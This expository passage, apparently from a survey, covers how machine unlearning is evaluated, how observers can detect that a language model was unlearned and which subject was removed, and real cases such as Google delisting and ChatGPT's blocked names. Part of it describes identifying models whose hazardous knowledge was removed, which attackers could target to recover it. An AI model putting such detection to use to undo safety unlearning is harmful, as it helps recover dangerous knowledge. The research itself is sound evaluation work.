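The *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

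The test starts from a "truth ratio" for each question, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, both adjusted for length. Suppose the wrong answers average 0.10. If the original model gives the right answer 0.40, the ratio is 0.25. A retrained model might give it 0.11, for a ratio of 0.91, because it hasn't learned which answer is right. A model whose unlearning went too far might give it 0.02, for a ratio of 5. A model never trained on text about the author would be unlikely to give the right answer such a low probability compared with the wrong ones.

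The benchmark then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a retrained model. For every possible value, the test compares the two models' shares of questions with a ratio below that value, and takes the largest gap. Forget quality is the p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forgetting too much or too little widens the gap and lowers the p-value. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none unlearned effectively.

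*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes the goal as behaviour on the forget set that is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's. But a high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. When the forget set covers 2 authors, with 40 questions, the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only if the gap exceeds about 0.30. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of 0.10 is enough. *TULIP* (2026) still uses the p-value, in one case after removing only 20 questions and answers about a sales contract, where the gap would have to reach about 0.45.

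The result also depends on how the right answer is worded. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changed substantially when the test used the original answers instead of paraphrases. An unlearned model could therefore pass the standard test and still behave oddly on the exact sentences it was trained on. An observer looking for a deleted record is most likely to try those sentences.

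More fundamentally, the test compares the distributions of ratios, not the ratios on individual questions. Suppose a model retrained without the data has a ratio of 0.6 on one question and 1.4 on another, while the unlearned model has 1.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The distributions match exactly, even though the unlearned model's ratio is wrong on both questions.

### A separate test for each record

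*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much leakage such averages can hide. Most unlearning papers apply the same membership test to every record, but some records are much easier than others for any model. The invented confidences below illustrate the problem.

| Picture | If the model never used it | If the developer unlearned it |
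|---|---|---|
| A typical dog | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| An odd-looking dog | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Unlearning over-forgets the typical dog and under-forgets the unusual one, so no single threshold separates the two unlearned values from the two unused ones, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. An observer who knows what value to expect for each picture can still identify both unlearned pictures.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. From each classifier they separately unlearned 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as shadow models and attacked the other half. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, they took 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. They converted each model's confidence in the correct label to log-odds and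 fitted a bell curve to each group. To attack a new model, they checked which of the image's two curves made the observed confidence more likely.

They compared the per-image test with the best ordinary test they could find, which learns one rule from half of the deleted and unused images and applies it to the rest. The ordinary test had an advantage because it learned from the model under attack. Without any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After unlearning with either of the two best methods, the ordinary test fell below 55%, which a developer might take as success. The per-image test beat guessing by two to three times as much. For example, if the ordinary test reached 54%, the per-image test would reach 58% to 62%.

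Individual images varied widely around these averages, and every method made some of the deleted images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. Results also varied by chance between runs of the same method. For one image, the test was usually confident and correct, but it was wrong on 10 of 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order in which they had processed the data. A person whose record is safe in one run could therefore be exposed in another.

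The two best methods also made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data, and combining gradient ascent with training on the retained data did so for nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues think this is because many methods train further on the retained data, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise it.

Few observers could train thousands of models, and Hayes and colleagues concede that their assumptions may be unrealistic in most settings. They defend the assumptions because privacy is about the worst case and because unlearning papers rarely specify the attacker. The test can also fail where a better one would succeed, if the confidences an unlearning method produces don't follow a bell curve, so passing it doesn't prove that a record is safe.

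### Stopping at the right error

If unlearning goes too far, the developer could stop sooner. Kurmanji and colleagues (2023) developed SCRUB, which moves the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original's on the retained data. The developer stops when the model's error on the forget set is about the same as its error on similar records it was never trained on. If training has gone past that point, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy.

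SCRUB was one of the two best methods in the image experiments by Hayes and colleagues, so the rule helps. But the rule matches an average error. In the example of the two dogs, the developer would need to raise the model's confidence on one picture and lower it on the other, and no single stopping point does both.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, attribute the difference between records to how strongly the model memorised them. Barely memorised records need little or no unlearning, while heavily memorised ones need a large change to the model. They therefore divide the forget set into groups of similar records and choose separately how to unlearn each group. They report substantial improvements for several methods, but their score compares the unlearned model's average accuracy with a retrained model's, so it doesn't show whether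 each record in a group is safe.

Hayes and colleagues found unlearning just as sensitive to timing in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 planted ones: random strings, invented private details, and false or adversarial answers. The model memorised all the planted items. They then tried to remove one type at a time by training further on the rest, and ran the per-record test after each pass.

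For the random strings, the test was least accurate after two passes. Its accuracy rose again from the third pass, and by the tenth it had returned to its level before unlearning. The model had first lost its unusual confidence in the strings and then become unusually bad at predicting them. For the other two types, the test's accuracy never fell below 80%, so there was no good point to stop unlearning.

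Hayes and colleagues tried to refine gradient ascent on the random strings by giving each string its own stopping point. They worked out how likely each string was under models that had never trained on it, and stopped unlearning a string once its probability fell below that level. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to any random string. The researchers stopped all unlearning when more than half the strings had reached their targets, and the test was still right more than 75% of the time.

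### Smoothing the labels

Another approach changes what the model learns to predict in place of the deleted label. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines gradient ascent with label smoothing, which normally trains a classifier to give every class a little probability. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.2, the target for a picture of a dog is 0.82 for "dog" and 0.02 for each other class, instead of 1 and 0.

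Because gradient ascent runs training backwards, Di and colleagues use a negative rate. With a rate of −0.2, each step lowers the probability of "dog" and raises the others. The model should then be wrong about the deleted picture but roughly equally unsure among the alternatives. The method also adjusts each record's rate according to how many retained records lie close to it, because a record with many near neighbours needs less forgetting.

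Di and colleagues report that their method improved unlearning accuracy by 66% over plain gradient ascent, with little extra computation. They also prove a privacy guarantee for the labels. It is strongest when the model's prediction for a deleted record is the same whatever its true label, in which case an observer can't recover the label from the model.

But an unlearned model can hide a deleted record's label and still reveal that the record was deleted. A model retrained without certain dog pictures would still recognise most of them as dogs. If the unlearned model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten classes for a clear picture of a dog, it shows the pattern that Golatkar and colleagues called the Streisand effect. Adjusting the rate for each record may reduce this risk, but a guarantee of equal predictions for every label encourages the behaviour that reveals the deletion.

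### A target that the developer doesn't have

All these remedies require knowing how well the model should do on the forget set, and the only way to find out is to retrain it without that data. Researchers can do this because their datasets are small. A developer who could afford to retrain a large model would release the retrained version and not need approximate unlearning.

The usual substitute is the model's performance on similar data it never used, but the two sets can differ in ways unrelated to training. In MUSE's second test, the deleted texts were the Harry Potter books, and seven of the eight methods had negative leakage scores, which suggests under-forgetting. The eighth scored +56.5%. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC must have been at most 0.64, and it may well have been clearly above 0.5. If it was 0.64, a ruined model that treated both sets alike, with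 an AUC of 0.5, would score −22%. Plain gradient ascent, which did ruin the model, scored −25%. Some of the apparent under-forgetting may therefore come from a difference between the texts. A developer without a retrained model would have aimed for an AUC of 0.5 instead of the retrained model's value.

The right error level also depends on which records people ask to delete. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that most studies delete randomly chosen records, and that results vary considerably with the choice. They used optimisation to search CIFAR-10 for the forget sets whose influence is hardest to remove. Even a fully retrained model made fewer mistakes on these images than on randomly chosen ones. If a developer raised the error on such images to the level of ordinary unused images, the model would do worse on them than a retrained model would, and the images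 would stand out.

### Forgetting what the model never knew

People who request deletion usually don't know what the model has learned about them. They may ask to remove facts the model never saw and leave out others it memorised. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this forget-set misalignment and tests it with the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark.

The experiment used 20 authors and 15 questions about each, in three groups of five. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups but not the third. One deletion request covered only the first group. A second covered the first and third groups, so it included facts the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the right answer before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

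| Questions | Before | After the first request | After the second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About authors to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Including facts in the forget set that the model had never learned hardly improved the removal of the others, and it did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it should have retained. Kim and colleagues trace this damage to the gradients, which determine how each step changes the parameters. If g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, h the gradient on the retained data and η the step size, one step raises the retained loss by about η · ⟨g, h⟩, where ⟨g, h⟩ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. For facts the model has memorised, this overlap is small because the step targets something specific to those authors.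 For facts it never learned, there is nothing specific to remove, so the step degrades the model's general knowledge.

After the first request, by contrast, an observer could still learn facts from the model that the request had left out. The model's recall of those facts fell only about as much as its recall of facts about other authors, so forgetting didn't spread to the rest of what it knew about the same person.

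Over-forgetting could also expose a removal request, although Kim and colleagues measured the damage to the model, not whether an observer could detect the request. If gradient ascent makes the model unusually bad at a fact it never learned, a membership test could flag that fact as deleted training data. The observer would then correctly infer that somebody had asked for the fact to be removed, even though it was never in the training data.

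The proposed remedy is to build the forget set from the model's own answers. The developer repeatedly prompts the model for details about the person and keeps those it gives consistently. With this approach, unlearning came close to the ideal result on several measures. The method also targets false claims that the model consistently repeats, and it doesn't require the original training data.

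## Experiments on recognising an unlearned language model and its missing subject

The membership tests in the last section require a record that the observer already has. Someone who downloads a language model, or pays to use one, may have no such record and may not know whether the developer unlearned anything. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, by Chen and colleagues (not the group that attacked classifiers in 2020), tests whether a model's replies to ordinary questions are enough to show that it has been unlearned. The researchers worry that attackers trying to recover dangerous knowledge could identify the unlearned models and use their computing power only on those.

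Detection also has honest uses, such as helping users notice if a company has deleted facts it merely finds inconvenient. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that unlearning could be used this way.

### How the replies break down

Chen and colleagues used four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They made each model forget the WMDP questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, once with RMU and once with NPO. Chat models already know much of this material, so the researchers didn't have to teach it to them first, and any change in their behaviour comes from the unlearning.

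The models lose coherence on WMDP questions after either NPO or RMU. The NPO version of Yi-34B printed strings of placeholder symbols that users don't normally see.

On other subjects, RMU changes the model's replies less than NPO does. For example, when asked how much an economy grew if GDP per person rose from $10,000 to $15,000, the original Zephyr-7B sets out the formula and gets 50%. The RMU version gives almost the same working and the same result, while the NPO version writes "Solution" followed by a few commas and stray words. Chen and colleagues also measured the word overlap between the unlearned and original Yi-34B's replies to unrelated questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.25 after RMU and 0.016 after NPO.

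NPO badly damaged some of these models. Yi-34B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 72% to 42%. RMU lowered the four models' scores by only 1 to 4 points.

NPO can do less damage than this. Peleg and colleagues chose settings that kept their models usable, then removed four topics one after another, including the 1986 Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. After NPO, Llama-3.2-3B answered 25% of questions on the removed topics with gibberish, and Ministral-3-3B answered 13% that way. After gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, the figures were 84% and 94%. A language model judged the replies, and people disagreed with it in 4 of 278 cases. Broken replies are therefore a common sign of unlearning, but how common depends on the method and its settings.

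### Telling the versions apart from their text

An observer who doesn't know which subject is missing may not ask about it, so Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in replies to unrelated questions. For each model, they collected the original and unlearned versions' replies to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. They trained a classifier to identify which version had written a reply, and tested it on replies to 355 new questions from each set and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of everyday chat prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies the classifier attributed correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

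| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 99.4 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.9 |

After NPO, a single reply on any subject was nearly always enough to recognise an unlearned model. Damage to the model can't be the whole reason, because Qwen lost only about 5 points on MMLU and was as easy to recognise as the others.

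After RMU, the classifier's accuracy on replies to unrelated questions ranges from about chance to nearly perfect. For Zephyr's replies to MMLU questions, it is 53.7%, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The test has 710 replies, one from each version of the model to each of 355 questions, and a classifier that guessed at random would score within 3.7 points of 50% about 19 times in 20.

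Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. Four models are weak evidence for this, since they come from different families and each had its own RMU settings. Qwen, with 14 billion parameters, was slightly harder to detect than Llama, with 8 billion. Yi-34B does stand out as easier to detect, but something other than its size could be the cause.

It isn't clear which features of Yi-34B's replies the classifier relies on. Fluency probably isn't one of them. The researchers measured how predictable the replies were to GPT-2, an older language model, and on MMLU questions the scores looked the same before and after RMU. They also had another model paraphrase text without changing its meaning, and the classifier's accuracy for Llama on MMLU fell only from 78.9% to 78.1%. If they paraphrased the replies, the trace of unlearning lies more in their content than in their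 wording. However, the paper says in one place that they paraphrased the replies and in another that they paraphrased the questions, which would show much less.

Accuracy also depends on the classifier's training data and its text encoder, the part that turns a reply into numbers, so a low score shows only that one classifier failed. A classifier trained only on replies to WMDP questions was 52% to 61% accurate on MMLU, probably because it had learned to spot gibberish and the MMLU replies contained none. On UltraChat, the classifier recognised 87.5% of Yi-34B's replies with the best encoder and 60% to 69% with the others.

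### Traces in the activations

Chen and colleagues trained another classifier on the activations of the last layer, just before the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. A 100-token reply from Zephyr yields 409,600 of these activations. The classifier that read the text was right for 53.7% of Zephyr's MMLU replies after RMU. The one trained on activations was right for 98.6%, and its accuracy was above 98% for every model, method and set of questions.

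To find where unlearning leaves its trace, the researchers took 3,000 replies to MMLU questions and looked for the direction in which the activations varied most, like the long axis of an oval cloud of points. Each activation's position along that axis is a single number, which makes the original and unlearned versions of the model easy to compare.

After NPO, the positions in the last layer had clearly shifted. After RMU, they overlapped with the original model's in that layer but had shifted in the layers that RMU retrains, slightly in layer 7 of Zephyr and by a large amount in layers 13 and 14 of Yi-34B. This fits how RMU works, since it keeps the activations for unrelated text close to the original ones but not identical. Later layers build on these altered activations, so the difference reaches the last layer in a more complicated form that a neural network can learn but that isn't visible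 along a single axis.

Chen and colleagues also show maps of the last layer in which the two versions form separate clusters. The maps are weak evidence by themselves, because the program that draws them uses the correct labels to arrange the points. The classifier's accuracy on new replies is much better evidence.

Reading activations requires the model's weights, so this test works on published models but not on a service that returns only text. The classifier also needs training examples. If the original model isn't available, an observer could unlearn another open model and train the classifier on that. Chen and colleagues tried this with RMU, taking half the test questions from WMDP and half from MMLU. The table's rows show which model supplied the training examples, and its columns show which model was tested.

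| Trained on | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.9 | 75.0 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0 | 99.6 | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.5 | 82.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Yi-34B | 94.2 | 75.3 | 95.4 | 99.9 |

According to the paper's text, the classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi were between 82.45% and 99.58% accurate on other models, but two of the results for Llama are close to 75%. A classifier would score 75% if it recognised every WMDP reply and guessed on the MMLU replies, so those two results are not evidence that the trace in unrelated replies carries over to Llama. The classifier trained on Llama did little better than guessing on the other three models.

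The scores of 94% and above show transfer to unrelated replies. This is surprising because separately trained networks have no shared coordinates, and Chen and colleagues had to compress some activations and pad others with zeros to make their dimensions match. The classifier may be relying on something crude, such as the overall magnitude of the activations, which other kinds of training could also change.

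### A thousand replies

A developer who publishes only text might take comfort from Zephyr's 54%, but an observer can collect as many replies as he likes. Suppose the classifier is right about 54% of the replies from either version and its errors are independent. Out of 1,000 replies it gets 540 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 15.8.

A majority vote is wrong only if the classifier gets 500 or fewer replies right, which is about 2.5 standard deviations below its average, so the vote is right about 99% of the time. With 100 replies, it would be right just under 80% of the time.

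This calculation assumes that the classifier's true accuracy is 54%. If it is 50%, which the test on Zephyr can't confidently rule out, even a million replies won't help.

A majority vote also requires the classifier to be equally accurate on both models. Suppose the classifier labels 70% of the unlearned model's replies "unlearned", and 62% of the original's. Its accuracy is still 54%, the average of 70% and 38%, but a majority vote would label both models unlearned. An observer who knows the 62% rate can correct for this by raising the threshold from 50% to 66%, and 1,000 replies are then enough again. Measuring that rate requires the original model or a good substitute.

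The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier's errors are independent. Chen and colleagues sampled five replies to each question and counted a success if the classifier was right about at least one of them. For Llama after RMU, the success rate on MMLU was 84.6%, compared with 78.9% for a single reply. If the errors had been independent, all five attempts would have failed on only 0.04% of questions. The classifier evidently tends to repeat its mistakes on a given question, so 1,000 replies to the same question are much less useful than replies to 1,000 different ones.

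Errors on different questions may also be correlated. If any two errors have correlation ρ, n replies are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 replies are equivalent to only 91, and the vote is right about 78% of the time. Nobody has measured ρ for this classifier, so the 99% figure shows that a weak signal can be enough but doesn't establish that Zephyr could be identified in practice.

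### The missing comparison

In the main experiments, the classifier is trained on examples from the same two models it later has to tell apart. It learns to recognise RMU from an RMU model and NPO from an NPO model. If the original model is public, an outsider can approximate this by applying unlearning to it himself, but he has to guess the method, the forget set and the settings.

A more serious problem is that the experiments only test whether the classifier can tell an unlearned model from an untouched original. Developers change models for many other reasons, such as making them politer or teaching them medical terms. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers could tell different language models apart by their vocabulary and formatting, so two versions of one model may well be distinguishable too. To show that a trace is specific to unlearning, they would have to give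 the classifier replies from models fine-tuned for other purposes and count how often it wrongly labels them "unlearned". None of the paper's experiments, including those in the appendices, does this.

The accuracy figures therefore show that unlearning changes a model recognisably, but not whether an observer could tell unlearning apart from other changes. The transfer results suggest that RMU has similar effects on several models, but they don't settle this question either, because every comparison was also with an unmodified original.

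This matters because most altered models have not been unlearned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, count more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the Hugging Face website in July 2025. Suppose 30 out of 3,000 such models had been unlearned, and a detector found all 30 but also flagged 20% of the rest. It would wrongly flag 594 models, so only about one in 21 flagged models would have been unlearned. The 20% is hypothetical because no one has measured the real rate.

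The missing comparison weakens some results more than others. Ordinary fine-tuning might easily cause the subtle differences in Yi-34B's everyday replies, but it is much less likely to leave a model fluent on most subjects and incoherent on plague bacteria. That pattern is better evidence of unlearning than any of the classifiers provide, and it also shows which subject was removed.

### Finding the subject from test scores

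An observer can look for a missing subject systematically by giving the model a multiple-choice test in many subjects. Suppose it normally gets about 60% right on four-choice questions, but only 10 out of 40 on virology, which is what guessing would give. The expected number is 24, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1, so the result is more than four standard deviations too low. The MMLU test covers 57 subjects, so one or two would fall two standard deviations short by chance, but a shortfall of more than four would hardly ever happen that way.

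Chen and colleagues tested their models only to check that unlearning had worked, but the results after RMU show exactly this pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Cyberattacks | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.7 → 30.6 | 44.4 → 27.8 | 58.5 → 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 → 38.8 | 43.9 → 25.1 | 63.4 → 59.6 |
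| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 → 29.7 | 53.0 → 26.7 | 77.6 → 76.2 |
| Yi-34B | 74.0 → 30.8 | 49.3 → 28.6 | 72.4 → 70.6 |

An observer who has only one version of a model has to estimate its earlier scores, and can use other models to do so. All four original models did better on the biology questions than on MMLU, so a model with 76% on MMLU should get at least 76% on biology. The unlearned Qwen got 30%, which would be almost seven standard errors too low on a test of 40 questions.

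Cyberattacks are harder to identify as the removed subject because the original models knew less about them. If the observer expected Zephyr to score 44% and it scored 28%, he would need more than 140 questions for the difference to reach four standard errors. Removing a subject that a model barely knows causes almost no drop in its score on that subject.

Filtering biology out of the training data would produce the same score profile as unlearning it, but the model's replies may show which method the developer used. A model that never learned a subject usually still writes fluently about it, though often incorrectly, whereas all four RMU models became incoherent.

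### Testing a single prompt

Once they knew that a model had been unlearned, Chen and colleagues also tried to tell whether a given prompt belonged to the removed subject. One measure they used was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the model is certain and rises with its uncertainty. On WMDP questions, Zephyr's average entropy was 1.96 originally, 3.88 after RMU and 0.001 after NPO. RMU made the model unsure what to write next, while NPO made it almost certain, even though its output was nonsense. On MMLU questions, RMU raised the entropy only slightly, from 3.37 to 3.48.

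The researchers took typical values of four such measures from the NPO version of Zephyr and used them to sort prompts for the other unlearned models into related and unrelated. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was always above 70% and was highest for NPO. It was lower for RMU, possibly because RMU pushes entropy in the opposite direction from the NPO model used as the reference. For Qwen after NPO, all four published measures match the original model's to three decimal places on both WMDP and MMLU questions. This looks like a copying error and needs checking.

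This test needs token probabilities, and one of the four measures also needs the original model. More importantly, the reference model and all the tested models had unlearned the same WMDP material, and the observer had examples of it from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the observer could discover a subject he hadn't thought of.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* comes closer to that, using only the text of replies, without the original model. On three benchmarks, the observer could always identify the people or companies that the model had learned not to discuss from its unusual refusals, though the observer chose from a list of names that also occurred in the retained data. The paper gives the example of a clinical assistant that refuses only when asked about one patient and HIV treatment. The assistant reveals nothing about the treatment,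 but its refusal suggests a connection between the patient and HIV treatment.

### When a word from the topic causes the failure

An observer may come across the missing subject without asking about it. Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster, using direct questions about the accident and questions about other space missions that the model was meant to keep answering. They then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with RMU, the model repeated a single word over and over, and after unlearning with NPO, it answered C.

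In the training data, "Challenger" appeared only in questions to be forgotten, so the models partly learned to react to the word instead of the event. The RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case. Simply never having read about the accident would not make a model treat the two spellings differently. On 50 questions that used words from the topic in other contexts, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, the original model scored 70%. It scored 56% after RMU, 58% after NPO and 42% after gradient ascent with training on retained data.

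The damage also spreads to neighbouring facts. Peleg and colleagues asked 25 questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the accident, such as the year it first flew. The original model got 11 right and the RMU model got none, again more than four standard errors below what an observer would expect. The wider gap is easier to find, but it makes it harder for the observer to tell whether the developer removed the accident or the shuttle.

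The wording of the questions matters too. After this training, the RMU model's answers revealed only 4% of the facts when Peleg and colleagues asked for them directly. When they reversed the questions, asking for example which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, its answers revealed all of them. A test made up only of reversed questions would therefore miss the gap. The mismatch is suspicious, because a model that had never learned about the accident would fail both kinds of question. One such mismatch proves little, since ordinary models can sometimes recall a fact in only one direction, but the same mismatch across a whole topic is harder to explain.

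Most of the methods did much better when the training data also included reversed questions and retained questions that reused the topic's words. The exception was RMU, which still revealed almost everything when the questions were reversed. Even with the added data, the models lost some knowledge close to the topic. After Llama had unlearned all four topics, its score on the closest retained questions fell from 44% to between 17% and 31% with the four older methods tested in that setting, and to 39% with the method that Peleg and colleagues propose.

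### Reading the subject from the weights

An observer who has the weights of both the original and the altered model doesn't need to guess which subject to test. Zhong and Raghunathan find the main differences between the two sets of weights and flag any text that activates those differences unusually strongly. They don't need the data used to alter the model. On the model that Eldan and Russinovich had made to forget Harry Potter, the method flagged 91% of replies to questions about the books. On a model trained to scramble its internal activations when asked for harmful content, it flagged 95%, but only 36% on Zephyr-7B after RMU. Fewer than 2% of ordinary conversations triggered a false alarm.

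To look for a subject they didn't know in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a large collection of everyday conversations through each model and read the ones that produced the most extreme values. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. For the other two models, some were conversations in which the model answered questions on the removed subject with nonsense. The collection has to contain the subject, so this works better for a famous series of books than for one private person. *Watch the Weights* also tried the method without the original model, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others. *TRACE* (2026) reports that an observer with both the original and unlearned models may be able to rebuild removed text.

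The same method also detects ordinary fine-tuning, including on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan confirmed the emoji finding by testing the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen 2.5 used one in half its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama 3.1 in 6%. A change in the weights can therefore reveal a subject without showing whether the developer added or removed it. To find out, the observer has to ask the model about the subject and see whether it answers well or badly.

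## What deployed systems have given away

Researchers who remove information from a model themselves know what they removed, so they can check whether an attack identifies it correctly. Outsiders studying a deployed system depend on the company to confirm their guesses, and it may refuse. The closest public cases come from search engines, chatbots and the vocabularies of language models, though none has been shown to involve unlearning. Most were blocks on what a system displays or gaps in its training text, but they show how people notice that something is missing and how easily they mistake the reason.

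### Search results hidden for one name

Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, wanted Google to stop showing a 1998 newspaper item about the forced sale of his property when people searched for his name. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour in May 2014, and people in the EU have since been able to ask search engines to delist such links. Delisting is a block on outputs, since the article stays online and Google hides it only from searches that include the person's name.

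Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, showed that this rule can expose the person who made the request. (They are a different group from the Xue and colleagues who attacked image classifiers.) When Google delists a page, it tells the website which page but not who asked. Four British news organisations had republished the links they were told about, 283 in all, so the researchers knew which articles to test. Each article mentioned about two people on average. The researchers searched the British version of Google for each person's name together with the article's title. If the article didn't appear, that person had probably asked for the delisting.

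The method identified 80 people behind 103 of the 283 articles, or 36%. The articles probably didn't name the other requesters. As a check, the researchers repeated the searches on google.com, which didn't apply the rule at first. Every link missing from the British results appeared there.

Finding delisted articles that nobody has republished takes more work. Xue and colleagues collected 85,123 articles from the Spanish newspaper El Mundo by searching its website for words related to crime. They kept 4,164 that seemed likely candidates and ran 6,410 searches, each combining a person's name with an article's title. Two articles were missing from the results but came up in searches for the title alone, which is strong evidence of delisting.

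Two out of 4,164 articles isn't a recovery rate, because only Google knows how many of them it had delisted. The researchers conjecture that an attacker could recover 30% to 40% of all delisted news links in the EU. That estimate extends the British figure to other countries and assumes the attacker can get around Google's limits on automated searches. The researchers expect delisted social network links to be much harder to recover, since the roughly 13,000 Facebook links that Google had delisted by May 2016 are scattered among the pages of more than a billion users.

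The attack works because the observer can compare results with and without the block at the same time. This gives him the advantage of a two-version observer without keeping an old copy. Google could prevent the comparison by hiding the article from every search, but Xue and colleagues point out that many people would consider this censorship. Anyone who knows the article exists could also notice that no search finds it.

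The study also tested for a Streisand effect by comparing how often people searched for or tweeted each requester's name in the two months before and after the news sites republished the links. Google had search data for only 22 of the 80 requesters, and search interest rose for 10 of them. Twitter mentions rose for 20 of the 44 people with usable data. Republishing a link therefore didn't usually draw attention to the person, although one name appeared 31 times as often on Twitter afterwards, which may be chance. The news sites didn't say who had requested the delistings, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when coverage focuses on the requester's name.

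### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. It displayed an error message and ended the chat, even when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, as 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported. People then tried other names, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed six that triggered the error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza.

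Three of them had publicly known complaints or requests. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case, while his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had written publicly about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Techdirt inferred that OpenAI had responded by blocking his name, but OpenAI didn't confirm this.

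The other three are harder to explain. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Techdirt found no known reason for the block on Faber, a television news anchor. OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection. It wouldn't discuss individual cases further, and said only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

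404 Media also tested whether the errors were connected to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited work by both Zittrain and Turley. The reporter tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and none of them caused an error.

The episode suggests a block on outputs, not unlearning. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quoted him as saying that ChatGPT also broke down when his name was the answer to a question. The user hadn't typed the name, so the model must have been about to supply it. A model that had unlearned him would have output "I don't know" or another name, either of which would have been much less conspicuous than the abrupt error.

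It also misled people. Anyone who assumed that everyone on the list had asked for removal would have been wrong about Zittrain, by his account, and about Mayer, by OpenAI's. A block on a name also applies to everyone who shares it. On an internet forum for conspiracy theories, many users decided that the blocked name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. The press recalled another David Mayer, a theatre professor who had died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the professor's name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted his travel and bank payments for years. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block had anything to do with the professor.

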